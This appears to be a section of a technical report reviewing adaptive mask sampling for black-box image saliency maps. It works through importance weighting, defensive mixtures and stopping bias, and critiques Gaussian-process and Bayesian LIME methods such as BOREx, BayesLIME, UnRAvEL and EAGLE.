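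The choice of distribution matters even for fixed sampling. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that RISE's maps change with the share of visible cells and the density of the grid, and that maps usually differ more when the settings are further apart. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compared four formulas for turning masked scores into a map, including those of LIME and RISE. The choice of formula had little effect on performance, while segmentation and sampling affected it significantly. A researcher who uses fixed sampling can report one distribution for the whole study, but an adaptive sampler's distribution differs between images, and even between two runs on the same image.

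### Two cells the model treats alike

Suppose an image has four cells, and a toy model outputs 1 if cells 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. If each cell is visible with probability 0.5, independently of the others, then cells 1 and 2 each score 0.5, because half of the masks that show one also show the other. Cells 3 and 4 each score 0.25, the share of all masks that show both cells 1 and 2.

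Now suppose that a short first round happens to put cell 1 on top, and the sampler raises its probability to 0.9.

| Cell | Score with all cells at 0.5 | Score with cell 1 at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Cell 2 now scores almost twice as much as cell 1, although the model treats them identically. Cell 1 is nearly always visible, so showing cell 2 nearly always produces a 1. A sampler that gave the extra probability to whichever cell scored highest would switch to cell 2 in the next round, then back to cell 1, and keep alternating.

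The four-cell scores violate symmetry, the game-theoretic rule that two players who contribute equally to every coalition should receive the same credit. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE's score is one of the two averages in the Banzhaf value, a symmetric measure that takes the average over coalitions with the player and subtracts the average over coalitions without it. The symmetry depends on both averages giving every coalition equal weight. Subtracting the average over masks that hide the cell, as Hatakeyama and colleagues did for RISE, brings cells 3 and 4 down to zero but leaves cell 1 at 0.5 and cell 2 at 0.9.

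The ranking is still defensible, since both cells that affect the model's output are above both that don't. But the sampler hardly ever hides cell 1, and this has shrunk the cell's lead over cell 3 from 0.25 to 0.05. With 200 masks, the standard error of that lead is about 0.04 under either distribution, so the lead has fallen from almost six standard errors to little more than one, making cell 1 harder to recognise as important.

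These figures assume that the code divides each cell's total by the number of masks that showed it. RISE can divide by a constant because all its pixels are visible equally often. An adaptive sampler that divided by a constant would cause a different error. If the first round wrongly favoured cell 3 and raised its chance of being visible to 0.9, cell 3 would score 0.45 and cell 4 would still score 0.25, only because cell 3 appeared more often. The next round would then favour cell 3 again.

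### Weighting each mask back

Statisticians solved the general problem with importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to estimate an average over another. The formulas below are standard, but the numbers for masks were calculated for this report.

Let p(m) be the probability of mask m under the original distribution and q(m) its probability under the adapted one. In the sum over all masks that defines RISE's score, multiplying and dividing each term by q(m) changes nothing:

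S(λ) = ( 1 / P(M(λ) = 1) ) · Σ [ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · p(m) / q(m) ] · q(m)

Here P is the probability under the original distribution. The sum is now an average over q, so masks drawn from q can estimate it:

S(λ) ≈ ( 1 / (N · P(M(λ) = 1)) ) · Σ w(Mᵢ) · f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ), with w(m) = p(m) / q(m)

A mask that the new sampler draws twice as often as the old one counts half as much.

Weighting the masks restores all the original scores in the example, where only cell 1's probability changed. Masks that show cell 1 get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556, and masks that hide it get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The model outputs 1 on 45% of the new masks, all of which show cell 1, so the weighted average is 0.45 × 0.556 = 0.25. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.5 for cell 1, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for cell 2. Cell 3 gets 0.25 because only half of those masks show it.

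On RISE's 7-by-7 grid, the weight is a product of 49 such ratios. The code can compute this weight before enlarging the grid, and the random shift cancels if both samplers use the same shift.

*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes the usual loop of drawing samples, weighting them, adapting the distribution, and repeating. IASSA omits the weighting. Adding it would be valid even though each distribution depends on earlier answers. *Stochastic adaptation of importance sampler* (2007) explains that this dependence can be almost arbitrary because the sampling distribution cancels. The next round's weighted average therefore has the right expected value, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

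When combining rounds, it isn't safe to give more weight to those that look precise. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that a round's estimated variance is typically correlated with its estimate, and suggests weighting round k by √k instead. If the variance falls as some power of k between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most an eighth more variance than with the best weighting.

### A discarded region can't return

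The correction requires q(m) to be positive for every mask that contributes to the original average. A hard threshold breaks this condition. Suppose the first round has only ten masks. About five of them show cell 2, so its average has a standard error of roughly 0.22, almost as large as the 0.25 gap between relevant and irrelevant cells. A sampler that drops low-scoring cells could easily drop cell 2.

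If the sampler then hides cell 2 in every later mask, the model always outputs 0, so every cell scores zero in these rounds, however many masks follow. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the masks that would reveal the mistake have probability zero. If the sampler instead keeps cell 2 visible in every later mask, cell 1 scores 1 and the other three score 0.5, so cell 2 looks like a cell the model ignores.

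IASSA's threshold can create this risk, and so can pruning in HiPe, a method that subdivides important regions and drops the rest.

The average weight is a partial check on whether q covers everything, in which case it should be close to 1. When the sampler always hides cell 2, every weight is 0.5, because half of the original distribution is missing. But many programs rescale the weights to average 1, a version called self-normalised importance sampling, so the average can no longer reveal the gap.

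A very small sampling probability can harm the estimate nearly as much as a probability of zero. In one of Owen's examples, an adaptive sampler estimates the chance that the larger of two normally distributed numbers exceeds 6. Either number is equally likely to be the large one. Over ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the sampler moved towards cases where one particular number was large, and its estimate ended up at about half the true probability. A mask sampler could make the same mistake with a classifier that recognises a dog from either its head or its tail, if the sampler found the head first and then rarely showed the tail without the head.

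### When concentrating queries pays

Uneven weights add noise, because a few heavily weighted masks can dominate the average. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

N_eff = ( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ N / ( 1 + Var(w) )

The effective sample size, N / (1 + Var(w)) for N masks with importance weights w, estimates how many equally weighted draws from the original distribution would be as informative. With cell 1's probability at 0.9 and the others at 0.5, Var(w) is 1.78, so 4,000 masks count as about 1,440. Each additional cell moved to 0.9 divides the effective sample size by another 2.78, so with five cells at 0.9, 4,000 masks count as about 24.

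But *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that this formula is a loose approximation. It leaves out the function being averaged, so it gives the same figure whether the large weights fall on masks that matter or on masks where the model outputs 0. It also can't exceed N, although a good sampling distribution can give a better estimate than the original one. For a non-negative score, the ideal is to draw each mask in proportion to its original probability times its contribution to the average. This favours masks with high scores, which is the statistical argument for concentrating queries on promising regions.

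The benefit of adaptive sampling depends on how hard the problem is for fixed sampling. In the four-cell example, the scores of relevant and irrelevant cells differ by 0.25. The standard error of a relevant cell's score is 0.061 with 200 masks and 0.014 with 4,000, so 200 fixed masks are enough to tell the cells apart, and there is little reason to adapt.

A harder model might output 1 only if five particular cells of a 7-by-7 grid are all visible. With fixed masks at 0.5, it outputs 1 on average once in 32 queries. The five relevant cells score 0.0625 and the other 44 score 0.031. With 200 masks, the standard error of a relevant cell's score is 0.025, close to the gap between the two scores. With 4,000 masks, it is 0.0055. The table compares fixed masks with several adapted samplers, all with correct weights. The variance of a single term in a relevant cell's score is 4 · Σ p(m)² / q(m),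 summed over the masks on which the model outputs 1, minus the square of the score.

| Masks | Standard error for a relevant cell | Effective sample size in theory |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, every cell at 0.5 | 0.0055 | 4,000 |
| 200, every cell at 0.5 | 0.025 | 200 |
| 200, the five relevant cells at 0.9 | 0.0037 | 1.2 |
| 200, those five and five irrelevant cells at 0.9 | 0.074 | below 1 |
| 200, the same ten cells at 0.7 | 0.016 | 35 |

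When the masks concentrate on the right five cells, 200 of them give a better estimate than 4,000 fixed masks, even though their effective sample size is only about one. When they also concentrate on five wrong cells, the standard error is three times that of plain sampling. Most of that error comes from rare masks with very large weights, so a typical run would include none of them and produce a score that is too low, with no visible sign of the error.

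Five wrong cells is a realistic number. A first round of 100 masks would produce about three 1s. All three of those masks would show the five relevant cells, but each irrelevant cell also has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three, so five or six of the 44 would tie with the relevant ones. Adaptive sampling can help most when the model rarely returns 1 for random masks, but that is also when a short first round provides the least information. If the first round is doubtful, raising the same ten cells only to 0.7 seems sensible, since it still cuts the variance by more than half (last row).

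A saliency map adds a further difficulty because the same set of masks is used to estimate every pixel's score. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, shows that samples suited to estimating one quantity can be poor for another. For a standard normal variable, a sampler centred on 2.326 cut the variance of the estimated probability of exceeding 2.326 by a factor of 37, but the same samples increased the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of 1,433.

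### Keeping some masks from the original distribution

Every adaptive sampler has to divide its queries between exploitation, which follows up regions that scored well, and exploration, which tests regions with little data so far. Some samplers use an acquisition function, which scores possible next queries by how useful their answers are likely to be. A simpler way is to keep drawing some masks from the original distribution.

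Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture. The sampler draws a share α of the masks from p and the rest from its adapted distribution g:

q(m) = α · p(m) + (1 − α) · g(m)

Since q(m) is never smaller than α · p(m), no weight can exceed 1/α, and every mask possible at the start remains possible. Hesterberg proves that, with suitably normalised weights and many samples, the variance is at most 1/α times that of plain sampling. The recommended value of α is between 0.1 and 0.5.

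In the 49-cell example, drawing half of the 200 masks from the original distribution makes a bad guess almost harmless. With five relevant and five irrelevant cells at 0.9 in the other half, the standard error falls from 0.074 to 0.023, slightly better than plain sampling. If the sampler has found exactly the right five cells, the mixture raises the error from 0.0037 to 0.0066, still close to the error from 4,000 fixed masks. The mixture seems worth using because there is no way to know how good the sampler's guess is.

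The mixture also lets a discarded region return. In the four-cell example, if the adapted half of the sampler always hides cell 2, a quarter of all masks still show it, each with a weight of 2.

Another remedy is to restart part of the search when it has become too narrow, but the effective sample size is a poor way to detect this. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, tested samplers made of several components on a target with five separate peaks. The effective sample size was 79% of the number of samples when each peak had one component, and still 73% when all five components were on the same peak. Their proposed measure, which counts components covering different regions, fell from five to one.

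Mousavi and Elvira then started 50 components from a collapsed position and let them adapt for 40 rounds. Without restarts, the sampler reached 3.6 of the five peaks on average. Relocating 40% of the components whenever the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples raised this to 4.75, but took 22 restarts. Using the new measure as the trigger raised it to 4.9 with about one restart. The mean squared error was 2.87 with the new trigger, 13.46 with the older one and 46.48 without restarts. The targets were smooth and two-dimensional, far simpler than the space of masks on a 49-cell grid.

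### Deciding when to stop

Adaptive sampling can also bias a plain average when the sampler uses early scores to decide how many more to collect. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this for procedures that sample more from options that have done well so far. An option that starts with unusually high scores gets more samples, which pull its average back towards the true mean, while one that starts with unusually low scores gets fewer, so its average stays low. In the paper's smallest example, the sampler tries two options once each, scores each try 0 or 1, and gives a third try to the option that did better. If both options have a true mean of 0.5, the expected average for each is 0.4375.

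The theorem doesn't apply directly to masks, because a single mask provides evidence about many regions at once. But the same risk arises if a sampler samples a region less after a few masks happen to give low scores, then reports the plain average of those scores.

Stopping on a good result biases the estimate upwards instead. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the example of sampling an option until it first yields a 1. If the true mean is 0.5, the expected average is 0.69. Picking the option with the highest average also biases the reported value upwards. A saliency method does both if it stops once some region looks important enough and then reports that region's score. Shin and colleagues show that when a procedure adapts its sampling, its stopping and its choice of option, the net bias can have either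 sign.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of queries in advance and split them into two batches. The first batch determines the mask distribution, which then stays fixed. The second batch uses new masks to produce the map, with importance weights and a share of masks from the original distribution. Chance results in the first batch can then make the map noisier but can't bias it. The drawbacks are that the first batch contributes nothing to the final average and that the second adds another round of waiting. Running IASSA until its map stops changing doesn't protect against this bias, since a map can also settle because the sampler no longer tests the regions that would change it.

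## Choosing the next mask with a statistical model

RISE averages scores to make a map, so an uneven choice of masks distorts the result. A sampler can avoid this if it treats each query as a measurement of an unknown function and fits a statistical model to the measurements. The function might give, for every position in the image, the drop in the class score when a grey square covers that position. If the sampler measures one corner ten times and another only once, the model's estimate is less certain at the second corner, but the function being estimated stays the same. The sampler can use that uncertainty to choose the next query.

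Burke (2017), in *Leveraging Gaussian process approximations for rapid image overlay production*, applied this approach to a model that predicted how interesting people would find a picture. Burke inferred each training image's interest from pairwise comparisons and trained the predictor on neural network features. To show which parts made a picture interesting, Burke hid regions and recorded the change in predicted interest. A full sliding-window scan would have needed many queries, so Burke chose which regions to hide using a Gaussian process's uncertainty. The resulting overlays were similar in quality to those from the scan and took significantly fewer queries.

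### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurement, it assigns every position an expected value and a standard deviation. It also has a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two positions vary together, which is usually more the closer they are. After n measurements, the prediction at a new position x is a normal distribution. If the expected value was zero to begin with and the measurements are free of noise, its mean and variance are

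μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the vector of the n measured values, K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured positions, and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured position.

Suppose that before the first query, the model predicts a score drop of 0 at every position, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Hiding one square then lowers the score by 0.5. At a nearby position whose correlation with that square is 0.8, the predicted drop becomes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.12. At a distant position with no correlation, both values stay the same.

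The formula for the variance does not include the measured values y. As long as the kernel stays the same, the most uncertain position therefore depends on where the earlier queries were, but not on what the model returned. A sampler that uses only uncertainty could compute all its queries before running the first one, so it is a form of fixed sampling. It becomes adaptive only if it re-estimates the kernel from the measured values as they come in.

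### Searching for the square that does the most damage

Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, made the next query depend on the answers. Their method also chooses the size of the grey square, which users of Burke's method had to set by hand. It goes through this cycle:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all measurements so far. Each one consists of a position, a square size and the drop in the class score. The first position and size are random.
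2. Predict the mean and the uncertainty of the drop for every position and each of eight sizes from 50 to 150 pixels.
3. Score all these candidates with an acquisition function and pick the best.
4. Cover that square with grey, query the model and record the drop.
5. Add the new measurement and start again, for a total of 200 queries.

The predicted mean then serves as the saliency map.

The acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the largest drop found so far. If y* is that largest drop, the standard form is

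EI(x) = (μ(x) − y*) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − y*) / σ(x)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. (The published equation subtracts the last term, and the algorithm then selects the lowest value. That doesn't fit a search for the largest drop, so a re-implementation should use the standard form.)

In the example above, y* is 0.5. The nearby position has an expected improvement of 0.0136 and the distant one 0.0004, so the search continues close to its first success. Once further queries have reduced the nearby standard deviation to 0.02, with the mean still at 0.4, the expected improvement there is practically zero and the search moves to the distant position. The search therefore does some exploration without a separate rule.

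However, expected improvement is designed to find a single peak, while a saliency map needs reasonable estimates everywhere. Suppose that hiding a dog's head lowers the score by 0.6 and hiding its tail lowers it by 0.3. Once the search has measured the effect of hiding the head, and hiding the tail seems unlikely to lower the score more, there is no reason to measure where the tail's influence ends. Expected improvement makes sense for Mokuwe and colleagues, who say that they want to locate the "global salient image region".

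Regions far from any query also look the same on the map as regions that don't affect the black-box model's output. The kernel in the experiments had a length parameter of 12. If distances are in pixels, the correlation between two squares of the same size falls to 0.52 at 12 pixels, 0.14 at 24 and 0.03 at 36. Beyond that, the predicted drop stays close to its starting value of zero. The algorithm also returns the uncertainty, and displaying it on the map would distinguish the two kinds of region.

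### Two hundred queries instead of 401,408

Mokuwe and colleagues compare their 200 queries with 401,408 for exhaustive search, about two thousand times as many. Exhaustive search tries eight square sizes at every pixel of a 224-by-224 image. But they also say that scanning every pixel is typically infeasible for larger images and that people use a grid instead. With steps of 8 pixels and squares that stay inside the frame, a grid scan takes about 2,200 queries for all eight sizes, or 441 for a 64-pixel square alone. These are about eleven times and twice as many queries as their method uses.

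The method was tested on 500 ImageNet images with VGG16, and each map was scored by the share of its total saliency that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. The Gaussian-process maps scored about as high as maps from methods that use the network's gradients, and higher than those from exhaustive search, which came last.

Surprisingly, the Gaussian process approximation beats the exhaustive map. If the exhaustive map contains the measured drops, even a perfect Gaussian process could only reproduce it. One likely reason is that the measure rewards concentrated maps. Expected improvement gathers the queries around one peak, and untested regions stay near zero, so they add little saliency outside the box. The exhaustive maps may also have been coarse, since a full scan of 500 images would have taken 200 million queries.

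In one example, the exhaustive map peaked in the bottom right corner, while the object was in the middle. The peak means that the class score fell when a square covered that corner, so the classifier may well have relied on it, though Mokuwe and colleagues count the peak against exhaustive search. They did not compute deletion or insertion scores, which would have tested the maps against the classifier instead of the boxes.

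The work of fitting a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries, because the computer has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per query. Fitting 200 queries takes only about 8 million operations, but fitting 4,000 would take 8,000 times as many. At 200 queries, scoring the candidates takes more computation than the fit. Each variance takes roughly 200² operations, so scoring all 401,408 candidates once takes about 16 billion. The method also needs the answer to each query before it can choose the next square.

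### BOREx starts from another method's map

*BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) uses the same loop but starts from an existing saliency map. Before the first query, the Gaussian process of Mokuwe and colleagues predicts a drop of zero everywhere, while the one in BOREx predicts the values of a map from another method. The query results then correct those values. Any method can supply the map, but if it is a white-box method such as Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, the combination is no longer black-box.

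BOREx also scores each square differently. It queries the model once with only the square visible and once with only the square hidden, then subtracts the second score from the first. Kikuchi and colleagues call the mask that shows only the square a flipped mask.

In the toy model that needs either region A or region B, the simple drop in score is zero for both, as it is for an irrelevant region C. With the flipped mask, A gets 1 − 1 = 0 and C gets 0 − 1 = −1. A now correctly ranks above C, though zero no longer means "irrelevant". Each measurement now requires a second query, but the two queries can run at the same time.

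The BOREx paper's example is a photograph of several goldfish. One square can hardly cover them all, and the classifier can still recognize goldfish from those left visible, so the simple drop was almost the same everywhere and the earlier method's map did not highlight the fish. The flipped measurement is higher whenever the square covers at least one goldfish, and the BOREx map highlighted them.

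The last change is in how the final map combines the predictions for different square sizes. The earlier method averages them equally, while BOREx weights each prediction by 1/r², where r is the side of the square. A drop caused by a square 150 pixels wide could come from any of 22,500 pixels, while a square 50 pixels wide narrows it down to 2,500, so the smaller square counts nine times as much.

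Kikuchi and colleagues tested BOREx on PASCAL VOC photographs with the classifier ResNet-152. They report p-values from a one-sided test of whether BOREx scored better than each alternative. The F-measure compares the saliency map with boxes drawn by people.

| BOREx compared with | Insertion | Deletion | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, used as the starting map | 1.0 × 10⁻²³ | 0.89 | 8.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
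| Grad-CAM++, used as the starting map | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0007 | 1.000 |
| Mokuwe and colleagues | 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.31 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

BOREx improved insertion in all three comparisons but improved deletion only over Grad-CAM++. A one-sided p-value of 1.000 suggests that BOREx made the F-measure of the Grad-CAM++ maps worse.

The p-values don't show how large any of these differences were, and with enough images even a tiny difference becomes significant. The comparison with RISE is also uneven, because BOREx used all the queries behind the RISE map plus its own, and more masks would have improved the RISE map too. The experiment therefore shows that BOREx can improve a RISE map, but not that it uses the extra queries better than RISE would.

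For a video classifier, where the masks cover a square over several consecutive frames, BOREx improved deletion scores over both RISE and Grad-CAM++, but not insertion scores.

Some of the failures come from the square shape of the masks. In a photograph with two chairs, no single mask fits both, and BOREx often marked only one. Deleting the marked chair left the other in view, so the classifier's confidence barely fell. In a picture of a bottle, BOREx concentrated on the lid, which lowered the F-measure because the bounding box enclosed the whole bottle. Kikuchi and colleagues suspect from the insertion and deletion scores that the classifier did use the lid. If so, the map was faithful despite its lower F-measure.

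The optimisation took 9.26 seconds per image on average, in addition to the time for the starting map. Kikuchi and colleagues recommend it for maps that need improving. Users would first have to identify those maps, for example by computing an insertion score, which takes more queries.

### How much the starting map helped

Kikuchi and colleagues compared the full BOREx method with versions that each lacked one feature. Removing the flipped masks, or replacing the area weights with a plain average, made all three scores significantly worse. Removing the starting map, which is the main idea of BOREx, made no clear difference to insertion (p = 0.38) or deletion (p = 0.22), and only a marginal one to the F-measure (p = 0.045). Most of the improvement over the earlier method therefore seems to come from better measurements and better averaging.

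On images where the starting map's own insertion score was below 0.6, the full method beat the version without a starting map in insertion (p = 0.003), but still not in deletion (p = 0.65).

Kikuchi and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect to BOREx adding little to a map that is already good. That would explain a small gain over the starting map, but this comparison is with a search that had no starting map, and there a good map should help more than a poor one.

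A low insertion score may instead indicate a difficult image. If the classifier is barely confident about the intact photograph, every map of it will have a low insertion score. A search from scratch may find little useful signal in such an image, so even a mediocre map helps. It also matters whether the limit of 0.6 was set before the overall result was known, because choosing the subgroup afterwards would make the p-value of 0.003 look stronger than it is.

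Another experiment varied the quality of the starting map by running 50 rounds of BOREx on RISE maps made with 0, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 masks. Insertion was better with 300 or more masks than with none (p below 0.004), but 1,000 masks were not reliably better than 100 (p = 0.08). Deletion did not differ reliably between any of the settings. Most of the benefit, if any, seems to come from a rough map.

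Kikuchi and colleagues found that a very poor map can mislead the search, which then reaches its fixed number of rounds before correcting the errors. In a photograph of an aeroplane, the RISE map highlighted the plane but also gave the ground a high score. BOREx still treated the ground as important, and its insertion score was lower than the RISE map's. More rounds could correct more of these errors. Going from 10 rounds to 50 improved the insertion, deletion and F-measure scores, while going from 50 to 100 improved only deletion and the F-measure.

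### Measuring the uncertainty of a LIME explanation

Grey squares test one region at a time, but each LIME mask hides several superpixels, so adaptive sampling for LIME means choosing which combination to show the model next.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, answered it with BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME's regression. Let Z be a table with one row of zeros and ones per mask, y the model's scores and W a diagonal matrix of LIME's distance weights. BayesLIME estimates the superpixel weights φ as

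φ̂ = V Zᵀ W y, with V = (Zᵀ W Z + I)⁻¹

With the same distance weights, this gives the same estimates as the regression in LIME. It also provides the matrix V, which measures how uncertain each estimate is and yields a credible interval around it.

Slack and colleagues computed BayesLIME's 95% intervals from 100 masks and checked whether they contained the weights that 10,000 masks would give. For four ImageNet classes, they did so between 91% and 95% of the time. The reference weights also come from LIME's linear fit, so a narrow interval only means that more masks would hardly change that fit. The fit may still describe the classifier poorly, and BayesLIME shares LIME's weakness with highly non-linear classifiers.

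The intervals can also be used to decide how many masks an image needs. After S initial masks, the estimated number still to go for a 95% interval is

G = 4s² / ( π̄ · (W₉₅ / 1.96)² ) − S

where s² is the weighted squared error of the fit, π̄ the average distance weight and W₉₅ the largest acceptable interval width. (Since the formula divides by 1.96 only once, W₉₅ is really the distance from the middle of the interval to its edge.) Halving the width takes four times as many masks in total.

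On images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 masks for the loosest setting and up to 20,000 for stricter ones, so any fixed number of masks would be too many for some images and too few for others. The stopping rule depends on the width of the interval, not on whether a superpixel looks important, which avoids the upward bias of stopping when a result looks good.

To choose masks, Slack and colleagues use what they call focused sampling. It draws a pool of random candidates and computes how uncertain the fit is about the model's score on each candidate z:

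variance(z) = ( zᵀ V z + 1 ) · s² · N / (N − 2)

It then draws a batch from the pool, with higher-variance candidates more likely to be picked, queries the model and refits. The paper reports a test on 100 ImageNet pictures of French bulldogs with VGG16, using 20 superpixels per image and batches of 50. The quality of the fit, measured as the estimated probability density of a zero error in the linear fit, settled within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random masks. Elsewhere, the paper reports a speed-up of up to a factor of two. Deletion and insertion scores would have been a more independent test, because the paper's measure comes from the same statistical model that chose the masks.

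### UnRAvEL stays close to the original image

Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, argued that a linear model is too simple to guide the choice of queries. Their method, UnRAvEL, fits a Gaussian process to the model's scores and picks query number n by maximising

−‖ x − x₀ − σ̄ε / log n ‖ + σₙ(x)

The first term penalises distance from the original input x₀, with a random offset that shrinks as n grows. In this offset, ε is random noise and σ̄ is a typical spread of the features. The second term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

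Saini and Prasad note that the uncertainty also shrinks, so the queries end up at x₀, the intact image, and they regard this as convergence. For an explanation, it looks more like a weakness, because querying the intact image repeatedly can't reveal which of its parts matter.

On three classification tasks with tabular data, UnRAvEL's top five features varied less between runs than LIME's. The average Jaccard distance (the share of features that two sets do not have in common) was 0.15 to 0.30 for UnRAvEL and 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME. For images, Saini and Prasad only show examples. They divided ImageNet photographs into 50 superpixels and explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a small classifier. UnRAvEL maps made with 100 queries looked similar to LIME maps made with 10,000. A later test that also involved Prasad found much worse results on images.

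### EAGLE's rule for the most informative mask

That test comes from *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026), which introduced EAGLE. EAGLE uses the same Bayesian regression as BayesLIME but derives its acquisition function from information theory. The best mask is the one expected to most reduce the entropy of the superpixel weights, which measures how spread out their probability distribution is.

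For a normal distribution, the entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of V, plus terms that are the same for every candidate. The reduction from a new mask z is therefore

A(z) = ½ log det V − ½ log det V₊

where V₊ is the matrix after the new query. In a regression, a new row adds to the inverse of V. If π(z) is the distance weight of the mask,

V₊⁻¹ = V⁻¹ + π(z) · z zᵀ

A standard identity, the matrix determinant lemma, gives the determinant of such a sum:

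det V₊⁻¹ = det V⁻¹ · ( 1 + π(z) · zᵀ V z )

The determinant of an inverse is the inverse of the determinant, so substituting this into A(z) cancels det V and leaves

A(z) = ½ log( 1 + π(z) · zᵀ V z )

The logarithm increases with its argument, so the best mask is the one that maximizes π(z) · zᵀ V z. Focused sampling also uses zᵀ V z, which is large for combinations of superpixels that earlier masks have tested poorly. EAGLE multiplies this term by π(z) to favor masks close to the original image.

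This rule doesn't use the model's scores, because V depends only on the masks and their distance weights. Chugh and colleagues use this fact in their proof. EAGLE adapts each mask to the earlier masks but not to their scores, so it is a well-planned form of fixed sampling. It could choose all 500 masks before the first query and run them in a single round.

Focused sampling is nearly the same, because the scores enter its formula only through s², which multiplies the variance of every candidate equally. This affects how strongly the random draw favours uncertain masks, but not which masks are the most uncertain. In UnRAvEL, the scores can influence the choice only when the Gaussian process re-estimates its kernel. Of the methods in this group, only BOREx and its predecessor, which use Gaussian processes to search for large drops, direct their queries towards regions where the model has already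 reacted.

EAGLE selects masks in batches of ten, taking the highest scorers under the same V, so a batch may contain near duplicates. If a mask has a value of a = π(z) · zᵀ V z, an identical copy has a value of only a / (1 + a) once V includes the original. EAGLE could update V after selecting each mask without any extra waiting, because the update doesn't depend on the black-box model's output.

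### What the bound on queries assumes

Chugh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated weights are within a distance ν of the true weights φ* after t queries if

t ≥ (1/κ) · ( (β + ‖φ*‖)² / ν² − 1 ), with β = σ · √( d + 2√(d · log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ) )

Here d is the number of superpixels and σ is the size of the noise. The proof assumes that the model's score is a linear function of the mask plus independent normal noise, that no mask vector is longer than 1, and that the masks cover every direction evenly enough. Specifically, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ π(z) · z zᵀ, which measures how well the masks test the least tested combination of superpixels, must be at least κt.

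They conclude that the number of queries grows linearly with d. This treats κ as a constant, but under their assumptions κ can't exceed 1/d, because the coverage of t masks of length at most 1 is divided among d directions. The bound therefore grows with the square of d. Growth is linear again if the desired accuracy is defined for ordinary zero-and-one masks, because these must be divided by √d to meet the length condition, which multiplies both the weights and the tolerated error by √d.

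More importantly, the proof never uses EAGLE's acquisition rule. The bound holds for any set of masks that is chosen independently of the noise and covers the directions evenly enough, as random masks generally do. The proof therefore can't show that EAGLE needs fewer queries than LIME.

### Stability on digits and photographs

The image experiments used 50 test images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, with 20 and 50 superpixels per image and 500 queries. Chugh and colleagues ran each method repeatedly and measured how much the top five superpixels overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical sets. The last row shows the score for five superpixels picked at random, calculated from the number of superpixels.

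| Method | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| GLIME | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| EAGLE | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| Random choice | 0.155 | 0.058 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on MNIST and came second on ImageNet to GLIME, a variant of LIME that draws its masks from a fixed distribution concentrated near the original image. UnRAvEL's explanations were about as repeatable as a random choice on MNIST and only slightly more repeatable on ImageNet, so the attractive examples from 2021 may not have been typical.

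Chugh and colleagues also counted how many queries EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME's results at 500 queries. For D-efficiency, which measures how much the masks have shrunk the determinant of V, EAGLE needed 380 on MNIST (24% fewer) and 390 on ImageNet (22% fewer). EAGLE's rule maximises the reduction in that determinant at each step, so an advantage on this measure is close to guaranteed. For a measure of whether the signs and ranks of the weights agree between runs, EAGLE needed only 60 queries on MNIST and 200 on ImageNet. At 500 queries, EAGLE took 0.69 seconds per MNIST image and 7.08 per ImageNet image, compared with 3.36 and 34.73 for BayesLIME.

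Stable explanations are useful but can be consistently wrong. EAGLE always takes the highest-scoring masks from a pool of 1,000, so different runs are likely to end up with similar masks, which produce similar errors. Chugh and colleagues report no deletion or insertion scores for the images.

Such errors are likely because classifiers aren't linear, and the best linear fit to a non-linear model depends on the masks. In the toy model that needs A or B, if each region is independently visible with probability p, the linear weight of A is 1 − p. It is 0.5 when half the regions are visible and 0.2 when 80% are. EAGLE favours masks close to the original image, and the regression then gives those masks extra weight, so distance counts twice. Slack and colleagues compared focused sampling with random sampling and found that it did not converge to different weights. EAGLE would need the same check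 because it favours nearby masks more strongly.

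## Masking large regions first and subdividing the important ones

A sampler can also narrow its search without a statistical model. It hides large blocks first, then splits those whose removal lowers the class score and tests the pieces. IASSA combined a coarse-to-fine search with a second network's attention map, which made it hard to tell which of the two helped. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) used splitting alone. Its method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), uses no random sampling, so two runs on the same image give the same map.

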